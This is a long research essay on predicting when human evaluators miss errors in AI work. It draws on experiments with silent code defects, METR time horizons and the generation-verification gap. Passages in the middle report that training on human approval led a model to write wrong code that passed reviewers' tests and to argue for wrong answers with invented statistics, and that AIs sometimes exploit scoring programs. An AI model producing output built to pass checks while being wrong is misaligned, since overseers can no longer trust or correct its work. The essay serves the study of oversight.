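Each task had only twelve attempts, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from almost zero to 38% for the class-merging defect and from 43% to 95% for the refund defect. The order of the tasks in the middle could easily change in a repeat, but the two extremes are clearly different, even though both tasks asked for one short function and both defects were simple. The class-merging defect is a "less than or equal to" sign where there should be a "less than", and it shows up only if someone tries two classes where one starts at the exact minute the other ends.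 The other task is about refunds, and its defect shows up as soon as someone enters one.

How visible a defect is also depends on who is checking and whether they have seen how their earlier solutions did. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. After the first three tasks, all participants saw how their solutions had done, and in the second round the success rate rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to check beyond the supplied tests, but more of their checks produced evidence of the defect (57% of attempts, up from 42%), and they recognised that evidence more often when they had it.

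A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a blatant one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. If the effect is real, it is a problem for the oversight of reliable AI, where the last visible failure usually happened long ago.

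### Whether more time finds more errors

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of this difference must be a result of detection, because the recorded time ran until the participant handed in the program and so included diagnosing a caught defect, changing the code and testing again. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that people would catch more defects if they checked for longer.

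Fixing can't be the whole explanation, because Kaufman and colleagues still found a difference, though a smaller one, when there was nothing to fix. Their participants took 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Suspicion may also explain part of that gap. In the think-aloud sessions, people who judged an assertion wrong often worked through an example that would break it, usually to confirm a doubt they already had. But participants who wrongly rejected a correct assertion took only 5 seconds longer than those who accepted it (108 against 103). If doubt alone were enough to slow people down, these participants should have been slow too. So some of the extra time probably went into work that exposed the error.

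Between tasks, however, longer reviews did not go with more success. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-merging function, which one in twelve fixed, and 6.1 minutes on the refund function, which nine in twelve fixed. Across all six tasks, the correlation between average time and success is about −0.37. Six tasks are too few to show that longer checks do harm, but a team that used average review time to judge how well these functions were checked would have ranked the two extremes in the wrong order.

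Neither of these two experiments randomly assigned people to spend more time, which would have separated cause from effect. The second study in Recchia and colleagues comes closest to this. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a third. As in the first study, they knew the AI was usually right.

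After the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Those who had only GPT-4's answer to work from were right 74% of the time, and those who also had a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4 were right 73% of the time. Accepting every answer unread would have scored 75%. A comparison group of ten people who never saw the AI's answers scored 73%. Recchia and colleagues offered later participants a bonus of $15 for each correct answer, a large sum for 20 minutes' work, but confidence in the wrong answers still rose.

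Their explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who looks up four of them and finds them all correct may trust the answer more, even though none of the four had anything to do with the mistake. The plumber's accountant can do the same thing with the tax return. Each matching receipt makes the return look sounder, but the accountant can't find the cash job by matching receipts.

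Recchia and colleagues tried a remedy in their first study, where people questioned a chatbot for a few minutes. Half of the participants first read an argument for each of the two possible answers. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions where the AI's answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned to test for this, and they found no such benefit from the suggested research questions in their second study. The improvement in the first study would make sense if the second argument contained evidence that participants wouldn't have looked for.

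The second study also found that the probability participants gave to the right answer varied more between questions than between people, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale. Some of the variation between questions only reflects whether the AI was right. The pattern still fits the programming results, in which the miss rate depended heavily on the item, and that is encouraging for predicting misses from features of the work.

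Other ways of adding effort did no better. Kaufman and colleagues gave some participants a plain-English comment explaining the assertion. An accurate comment raised the average time from 94 to 115 seconds but did not improve accuracy. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with no comment (54% against 63%, a difference that could be chance) and more confident (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). Extra time seems to help when people spend it on a check that could expose the error, but it can make matters worse when they spend it looking for confirmation.

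One of the self-ratings was somewhat informative. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated how thoroughly they had checked each program, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for the silent defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and failed on the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings weren't useful for comparing different people, since some give higher numbers than others. A team could treat a rating below the reviewer's own average as a reason for a second look, but the rating exists only after the review, so it can't predict which tasks will cause trouble.

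### The same tasks with harder errors

On this evidence, whether evaluators miss an error depends on the particular error. Wen and colleagues tested this more strictly by holding the tasks fixed and changing only the errors, comparing models before and after training on approval. They used two small open-weight models, both now old, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems.

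For the reading questions, the training reward came from a model trained to predict human judgements, either of the same kind of answer or of chatbot replies in general. There were too few human judgements of programs to train such a model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

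Training made people approve the programs more often, by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The reading answers followed the same pattern with smaller gains in approval. The miss rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

- On reading with the first kind of reward, the miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, or 24.1 points.
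- On reading with the general reward, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, or 23.5 points.
- On programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, or 18.3 points.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. The increase wasn't limited to a few gullible people either, since between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward for approval was the cause.

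After training, the errors were less visible. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests and the earlier model's did not, even though the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full test suite and the earlier model's passed 58%. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their tests, which it was good at passing. On the reading questions, the earlier model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for one answer and supported it with invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations.

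This counts against any measure defined on the task alone, including perceived difficulty and completion time, because its value for each question was the same before and after training. In the first reading comparison, the miss rate was 41% for the earlier model and 65% for the later one. The best single prediction for both is the midpoint, 53%, which is off by 12 points in each case.

The log-odds of detection fell by 0.99 in both reading comparisons and by 0.78 in programming. On the steeper of the two invented curves used earlier to explain the regression test, they fall by 1 when a task takes ten times as long. If real tasks followed that curve, training would have made errors in a ten-minute task about as hard to catch as errors in a hundred-minute task were before.

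If training raised the miss rate by a similar amount on every question, a task measure could still put the questions in the right order, and a team could correct the overall level for each new model. But the team would have to count people's misses again after each round of training, and much of the reason for wanting a measure was to avoid doing that.

The silent defects illustrate the same point without any training. With the same task and instructions, the refund function had a blatant version that returned an empty result and a silent version that ignored refunds. The supplied checks flagged the blatant version and passed the silent one. This shows that two outputs for the same task can differ greatly in how easy they are to oversee, though it isn't a finding about people, because the experimenters designed the versions to differ in this way.

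Zhou and colleagues found a similar change as language models developed. The earliest models often produced text that anyone could see wasn't an answer. Models with more training, including training on human feedback, almost always answered, and many of those failures became plausible wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human feedback to have the same effect on AI-written safety research. They add that reviewers will be under pressure to get through large quantities of it quickly. They argue for this but don't test it, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues supports it only for small models and for tasks with a known answer.

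### Estimating visibility in advance

Error visibility predicts misses well in these experiments, but evaluators can't measure it on the output in front of them, since they don't know what the error is or whether there is one. A team can estimate it for a kind of work by splitting detection into two steps:

chance of detection ≈ chance that a check produces evidence × chance that the evaluator recognises it

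For the silent defects, the first chance was 49% (35 of 71) and the second was 86% (30 of 35). Multiplied, they give 42%, close to the 45% that participants noticed in all, because only two people found a defect by another route. Most of the misses arose at the first step, which is also easier to study without a large experiment. A team can take outputs with known errors, run its reviewers' usual checks, and count how many of the errors show up.

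Simple automatic checks can partly stand in for human reviewers. Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' verdicts on programs with the results of the two simplest tests and found a correlation of 0.59. Agreement between two evaluators judging the same program was only slightly higher, at 0.63. The verdicts correlated less with actual correctness, at 0.49, so the two tests were a better guide to what people would accept. People are likely to miss the errors in a wrong program that passes such tests. However, the researchers also used these two tests as the training reward, and the model learned to pass them without writing correct programs more often. An estimate of how visible errors are to people therefore needs to be kept out of training to remain useful.

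Reviewers' ratings of what their checks cover are a poor measure of actual coverage. Kaufman and colleagues had participants rate how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, the correlation between these ratings and the share of planted bugs the assertion would catch was 0.18. The form of an assertion was more useful for predicting whether participants would judge it correctly. The odds of a right verdict were about twice as high when the assertion included a type check or a simple arithmetic equality, probably because people can compare these directly with the description. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of 26 functions, but such features can be identified before review begins and without ground truth.

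These estimates hold only for the kinds of error the team has thought to include. The eleven people who failed to fix the fault with back-to-back classes would not have thought to plant one like it, because anyone who had would also have thought to test for it.

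## The time a human needs to do the task

A team can measure completion time without knowing anything about possible errors. Forecasters already use it to describe what AI can do, largely because of METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts needed strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed. METR attributed this to AI agents struggling to string many steps together, even though they usually have the skills for each step.

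METR's time horizons measure how often AIs succeed, and a program does nearly all of the judging, so they can't show whether people miss more errors on long tasks.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the original set of 170 tasks to 228. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person a second, and the longest takes less than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks attempts as pass or fail.

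METR times a task by hiring professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asking them to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AIs. Usually about four people try each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

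When nobody attempted a task, or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate of the human time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it did this for 29% of the 228 tasks. Among the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only 5 had measured times.

Each AI attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures. A METR research note from March 2026 gives a formula equivalent to this one:

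log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the task's completion time, h is the AI's time horizon and β is the slope. The fitting procedure finds h and β for each AI separately. For example, a hypothetical AI with an h of 10 hours and a β of 0.6 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of hundred-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

For the confidence intervals, METR redraws the data at random many times and refits the curve each time. It redraws the families of similar tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task. These are some of the horizons from early 2026:

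| AI | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). It follows a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so it isn't quite comparable with the others. All of these models now have stronger successors, which the 228 tasks can hardly measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists the results, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

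A few tasks can change an AI's horizon a lot, according to METR's March note. Without the tasks METR has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its midpoint outwards, so a more reliable AI can end up with a shorter horizon.

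The human times are also rough. METR calculates that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the horizons' doubling time never changed by 10% or more.

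METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its estimate of how long any single task takes, but oversight depends on estimates for single tasks. Suppose a company sends every task above four hours to a specialist reviewer. If its estimates are as rough as METR's, a task it estimates at four hours could easily take one hour or sixteen.

### How well completion time predicts AI success

Nguyen and Fithian fitted their flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Completion time predicts difficulty for AIs well over the whole range, but the curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is on average barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. An AI whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

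Most oversight experiments that count the errors people miss use tasks about as long as those in the flat stretch. If human error detection has a similar flat stretch, these experiments would find no effect of completion time even if it had a large effect on day-long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond the present range. It could flatten again or become steeper for tasks that take weeks.

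Even where the curve is steep, an AI's success rate varies a lot between tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. The figure would be about 60% if completion time fully determined the AI's chance of success and every attempt were independent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about 50% at that length was mostly an average over tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't.

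Timing people is expensive, and Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to avoid it by estimating human times from AI results. They used item response theory to estimate how difficult tasks from several collections were for AIs. On METR's original 170 tasks, this difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human completion time. They then used the fitted line to predict human times for Cybench, a collection of security challenges with records of how long the first people to solve them took. The predictions were within a factor of two for 92.3% of the challenges but explained only 45% of the variation. A strong correlation is easier to get on METR's tasks because they range from seconds to many hours.

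The drawback of this shortcut for oversight is that it requires knowing which AI attempts succeeded. For Cybench, a program can decide that by comparing a string of characters. Liu and colleagues also used open-ended office tasks, for which no such program exists, and had an AI judge the results. A team that had reliable verdicts on its AI's open-ended work would already have solved most of its oversight problem.

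### Work that people judge

The relation between completion time and success looks quite different when people judge the answers. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected 60,845 verdicts on answers to realistic work tasks from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. GPT-5 wrote the tasks as self-contained examples of the work listed for each occupation in a US Department of Labor catalogue. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored each answer from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written it. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. They also estimated how long each task would take a human, mostly between one and ten hours.

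They accepted 60% of the answers. When a task took a human ten times as long, the log-odds of acceptance fell by 0.27, which would lower a 60% acceptance rate to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found a fall of 1.08, which would lower a 60% rate to 34%.

The slope also depends on the kind of work. In half of the 22 job families, acceptance clearly fell as tasks got longer. In the other half, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. These six families show the spread:

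| Job family | Verdicts | Accepted | Change in log-odds per tenfold time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
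| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The flat result for healthcare rests on more than 5,000 verdicts, so lack of data can't explain it, though it might explain the flat result for law. Legal answers had the lowest acceptance rate of any family, so the work was clearly hard for AIs, but task length didn't predict which legal tasks were hard. A threshold in hours that worked for engineers would be of little use to a hospital.

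Mertens and colleagues suggest that their curve is much flatter than METR's because the tasks differ. METR's tasks have fairly definite solutions, while ordinary office work draws on a wider mix of skills and often has no single right answer. The researchers consider two other explanations less likely. Their tasks include none that take only seconds, but dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changes its slope (−0.99). Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

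Oversight failure could also explain the difference between the two slopes, because the acceptances are human verdicts and nobody independently established which answers were good. If workers miss more faults on longer tasks, their acceptance rate will fall more slowly than the share of good answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 answers to one-hour tasks are good, and that workers accept those 50 and 10 of the 50 bad ones, or 60% in all. If quality fell as steeply as in METR's data, only 25 of 100 answers to ten-hour tasks would be good. If workers accepted those 25 and 28 of the 75 bad ones, they would accept 53%, as the fitted curve predicts. The miss rate would have risen from 20% to 37%, and that rise would account for the whole difference between the slopes.

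The survey can't show whether anything like this happened. It also limited the models' answers to 700 words, which restricted how much extra checking a longer task could require. A worker judging a three-day task read about as much as one judging a one-hour task.

### Automatic scoring and human review

Human reviewers can be stricter than automatic tests. In the SWE-bench test, AIs fix real problems in public software projects, and a fix passes if it passes the project's automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, citing poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions. METR also says that AI performance drops substantially when work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

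By these accounts, a time horizon based on automatic scoring counts some work as successful that a maintainer would reject. The rejections show that people object to things the tests don't cover, but they don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the changes maintainers would accept contain a bug that both the maintainers and the tests missed.

Commentators have found similar gaps elsewhere. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from a separate index of AI ability, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. The suggested cause, that a benchmark that needs mechanical scoring will favour tidy tasks, is still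 plausible. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own real work, none met its standard for employees. The six included the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI ability.

METR has started to include such work. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, an AI has to design a new test of AI ability, which METR's researchers then score. They found none of the AI-designed tests useful. With tasks like this, measuring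 AI ability also depends on human evaluators, and a fault they miss would make the AI look more capable than it is.

### From completion time to oversight failure

The argument for using completion time to predict oversight failure is that a longer task has more places where something can go wrong. An evaluator has to redo part of the work to check each one. The evaluator's budget doesn't grow with the task, so they check a smaller share of a longer task and miss more errors.

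A small invented model shows which of these premises the conclusion depends on most. Every ten minutes of a task creates one place for an error, and each place has a 5% chance of containing one. The evaluator can check three places, always recognises an error in those places, and rejects the output if they find one.

| Task | Places for error | Places checked | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6 | 3 | 46% |
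| Ten hours, same budget | 60 | 3 | 85% |
| Ten hours, ten times the budget | 60 | 30 | 18% |

With a fixed budget, the miss rate rises steeply, as the argument implies. When the budget grows in proportion to the task, the miss rate falls, because a long piece of work usually contains several errors and finding any one of them is enough to reject it. An evaluator who wants to correct the work doesn't get this advantage, because they have to find every error. The advantage also disappears with a better AI. If each place has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the miss rate in the last row goes back up to 46%.

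The budget premise is therefore crucial, and whether it holds depends on what people decide rather than on the task. Experimenters often fix the budget. Wen and colleagues gave everyone ten minutes per program, and Mertens and colleagues limited the length of answers partly to spare their evaluators. Employers don't have to fix it. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model, partly because several people check the suspicious results. How far other organisations can afford this depends on how much checking costs.

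Longer tasks have more places for error in some kinds of work but not in others. Mertens and colleagues offer one way to interpret their slopes, in which a task is a chain of critical steps that must all go right. A steep slope then means that longer tasks in that field have many more critical steps, while the flat slopes for healthcare and several other families suggest that long tasks there have hardly more than short ones. The flat stretch in METR's data suggests the same for small software tasks, since AIs don't find 30-minute tasks much harder than 2-minute ones.

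METR's definition of a task also leaves out large batches of separate problems, which have many places for error. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. The completion time would therefore be one hour for the whole batch, the same as for a single problem. That makes sense for measuring an AI's ability, but an evaluator with one afternoon for the batch has a thousand answers to check, any of which may be wrong.

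The weakest premise is that checking means redoing part of the work. METR's own tasks are counterexamples, since each has a program that scores the result, whether the task takes a person a second or a day. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another problem. An evaluator can often test whether the system now runs without repeating the dead ends that came up during the work. Automatic scoring still needs some human review, because AIs sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR therefore has software flag suspicious attempts for people to examine.

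Completion time also includes time spent learning background that an evaluator may already know. METR times people who have little background in each task, and it thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew the project. A reviewer who wrote most of a program can skip that learning, but a reviewer from another team has to do it before reaching a verdict, so the same task can take the second reviewer much longer to check.

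None of the analyses by METR, Nguyen and Fithian, Liu and colleagues, or Mertens and colleagues tests whether completion time predicts how well people detect errors. The first three examine whether AIs succeed, and the fourth models whether people accept the answers. Experiments that counted missed errors provide little evidence that completion time predicts them, though they hardly test this on long tasks. People fixed some silent defects much more often than others in equally short functions, and training a model on approval raised the miss rate on the same tasks.

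A direct test could reuse the design of Mertens and colleagues, whose tasks take from minutes to more than a week. Experimenters would have to drop the 700-word limit so that longer tasks could produce longer answers. They would plant a known fault in some of the answers and record which answers experienced workers accept. They could then regress the log-odds of catching a fault on the logarithm of completion time, separately for each job family.

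Until someone runs such a test, completion time is more useful for predicting how often the AI is wrong than how often people notice. It still helps to forecast undetected errors, which depend on both. For example, an AI with a one-hour horizon and the slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data would get about 25% of six-minute tasks and 75% of ten-hour tasks wrong. If evaluators missed 30% of wrong outputs regardless of task length, undetected errors would rise from about 8% of outputs to 22%.

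The forecast changes with each new AI, because a longer horizon moves the whole curve. It also depends on which slope applies. If all the acceptances in the survey by Mertens and colleagues were correct, making a task ten times longer would raise the share of wrong answers only from 40% to 47%, and undetected errors from 12% to 14%.

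## The gap between producing an answer and checking it

Completion time would class a hard sudoku as a half-hour task, even though anyone can check a finished grid in two minutes. The generation-verification gap is meant to capture this difference, and it is often given as a reason to think people can oversee AIs that do things they can't. Leike gives the example of buying a smartphone, where working out which phone you prefer is much easier than building one. If most tasks are like that, people could go on checking AI work long after they could no longer do it themselves, and oversight would fail first on tasks where the gap is small.

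### Three definitions

Researchers use the term for three different quantities. One is a ratio of times:

time ratio = time to produce an answer ÷ time to check it

For the sudoku, the ratio is 15. A ratio below 1 means that checking takes longer than producing. The ratio doesn't measure whether the check is correct, so two tasks can have the same ratio and very different miss rates. It also depends on who produces the answer. An AI might fill in the grid in a second, and a two-minute human check would then give a ratio far below 1. Both times have to be measured on humans for the ratio to show whether people can check work without redoing it.

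Another version, the accuracy gap, is the share of answers that someone judges correctly minus the share of problems they solve correctly. A student who solves 40% of a set of problems and judges 70% of other people's answers correctly has a gap of 30 points. This gap can overstate how well someone checks answers, because a verdict has only two possible values and a coin toss gets half of them right. If 80% of the answers are wrong, a checker who rejects everything unread gets 80% of the verdicts right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting the score a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict, so the checker who rejects everything scores zero.

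The last version is the filtering gain, which is how much better a set of answers becomes when a checker throws some of them away. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call it verifier gain and define it like this:

filtering gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The gap between producing an answer and checking it is a suitable measure for systems in which an AI keeps producing answers until a checker accepts one. Lu and colleagues confirmed that this gap predicts the improvement in such systems, more closely when the AI has ten attempts than when it has three.

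The filtering gain depends on the miss rate, but it also depends on how good the answers were to begin with. If s is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and m is the miss rate, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × m)

In this invented example, the checker always accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

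| Right before checking | Right among accepted answers | Filtering gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

The miss rate is 30% in every row. The gain from checking falls from 25 points to 3 as the AI improves because the AI makes fewer errors for the checker to remove. A forecaster who saw only the falling gain could wrongly conclude that the errors had become harder to catch.

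### Puzzles, sums and essays

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), compares tasks by something close to the ratio of solving time to checking time. Sudokus and crosswords have a large ratio, because the solver has to try many candidates and the checker only has to compare one grid with the rules. The ratio is about 1 for adding two 900-digit numbers, because the checker has to go through all the digits again. It can be below 1 for an essay full of factual claims, because looking up every claim may take longer than writing the essay. Wei's most extreme example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

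Computer scientists have a formal version of the sudoku case. Roughly speaking, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find. Factoring is a familiar candidate. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051, but finding them from 8,051 alone takes some trial and error. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the same problem with two 1,000-digit primes. Checking the answer takes a split second but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difference.

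The theory of NP gives weaker support for human oversight than it may seem to, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. In the theory, some of these problems are hard to solve, but it doesn't establish how much of the work people give to AI is easy to check.

When a task looks easy to check, the easy check may establish only a weak claim. Wei says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that photos load and messages arrive, but not that the site keeps private photos private. Similarly, the people who missed silent defects in short programs had seen the programs work on the examples they tried.

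Preparation can also change the ratio. Wei points out that an answer key makes checking trivial, and that a thorough set of tests does nearly the same for some programs. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much a key helps by having AI models grade another model's answers to difficult maths problems. They compared the grades with the ground truth on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it. A model about four hundred times smaller scored 0.97 with the key. But overseers seldom have a key, because someone who already knew the answer would have little reason to ask an AI for it. To predict oversight failure, the gap should therefore be measured without a key.

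Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", under which tasks that are easier to verify are easier to train AI on. The ideal task has five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. If Wei is right, AI ability will tend to grow fastest on tasks where oversight is easiest. But it is hardest to guarantee that the verdict tracks quality, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for passing two quick tests.

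### Claims about every possible case

For some tasks, contrary to the usual intuition, checking an answer is harder than producing one. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do. Checking whether somebody else's program eventually stops can be very hard, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do it for all programs. Checking is harder because the writer can choose a simple program, while the checker needs a method that works on any program.

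Hard-to-check cases matter most when something selects for them. A company that reviews its code for security holes has to look everywhere, while an attacker can concentrate on hiding one. Critics of the intuition that checking is easier than producing therefore argue that checking an AI's work could be harder than producing good work, at least if the AI's errors are the kind that checkers miss.

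Overseers can send back work that is obviously hard to check, but this fails when wrong work looks simple and right. An employer who asks for a program that stops and gets one that nobody can follow can ask for a simpler program, or for supporting evidence such as a proof, which a computer can sometimes check. The function that merged back-to-back classes was wrong but easy to follow, so nobody would have sent it back for being too complicated.

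Another reply, which Leike makes in arguing for AI assistance, is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In contests to write malicious code that looks innocent, for example, a layperson can often see the trick soon after someone explains it. But confirming one flaw only gives a reviewer reason to reject the code. Before accepting it, they need to know that no serious flaws remain, and fixing each reported problem doesn't show that.

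Some flaws might also stay hard to confirm even after someone points them out. Many of these would have gone unnoticed, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Researchers can look for milder cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. Software is a good place to look because the truth can eventually come out. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

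Part of the disagreement is about how reliable a check has to be. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Auditors catch some frauds with a fraction of the effort that went into them, but miss others. If checkers may miss 50% of errors, many tasks are easier to check than to do, but far fewer are if they may miss only 1%. Comparisons of this gap across tasks therefore need to specify the miss rate allowed.

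Training an AI on reviewers' approval can select for errors that are hard to catch, even without any intent to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to look different from human ones, which would make reviewers' experience with human mistakes less useful. And because AI systems often share training data and even weights, their outputs may contain the same mistake, so comparing two AI answers would be a poor way to find it.

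Leike accepts that cryptography has exceptions to the rule that checking is easier. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. In the discussion, an audience member brought up digital signatures. They serve the same purpose as handwritten ones, but cryptographers designed them so that anyone can verify a signature and only the holder of a secret key can produce it. For some tasks, then, the size of the gap between producing and checking is partly a design choice. Leike thinks the question is whether checking is easier for the tasks we care about, which a few exceptions can't settle.

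### Tasks with many acceptable answers

If a question has exactly one right answer, checking an answer shouldn't be much harder than producing one, because the checker can work out the answer and compare. Chandak and colleagues point out that this method fails when many different answers are acceptable. Two engineers can write quite different programs that both work, so a reviewer who writes their own version, the most laborious way to check, may still not know whether the AI's version works.

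Having many acceptable answers also makes the task easier to do. Chandak and colleagues imagine someone who guesses at random and has a perfect checker. If A of the S possible answers are acceptable, this person needs S/A guesses on average. That is a million guesses if one answer in a million is acceptable, but only four if 250,000 are.

Checking an answer doesn't necessarily get easier at the same rate as producing one, because the producer can avoid borderline cases, while the checker has to judge whatever answer is given. A cautious builder can make a garden footbridge safe by using far too much timber, but it may take an engineer to judge whether somebody else's slender footbridge is safe. However, a large number of acceptable answers doesn't by itself make checking hard. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can identify them by their last digit.

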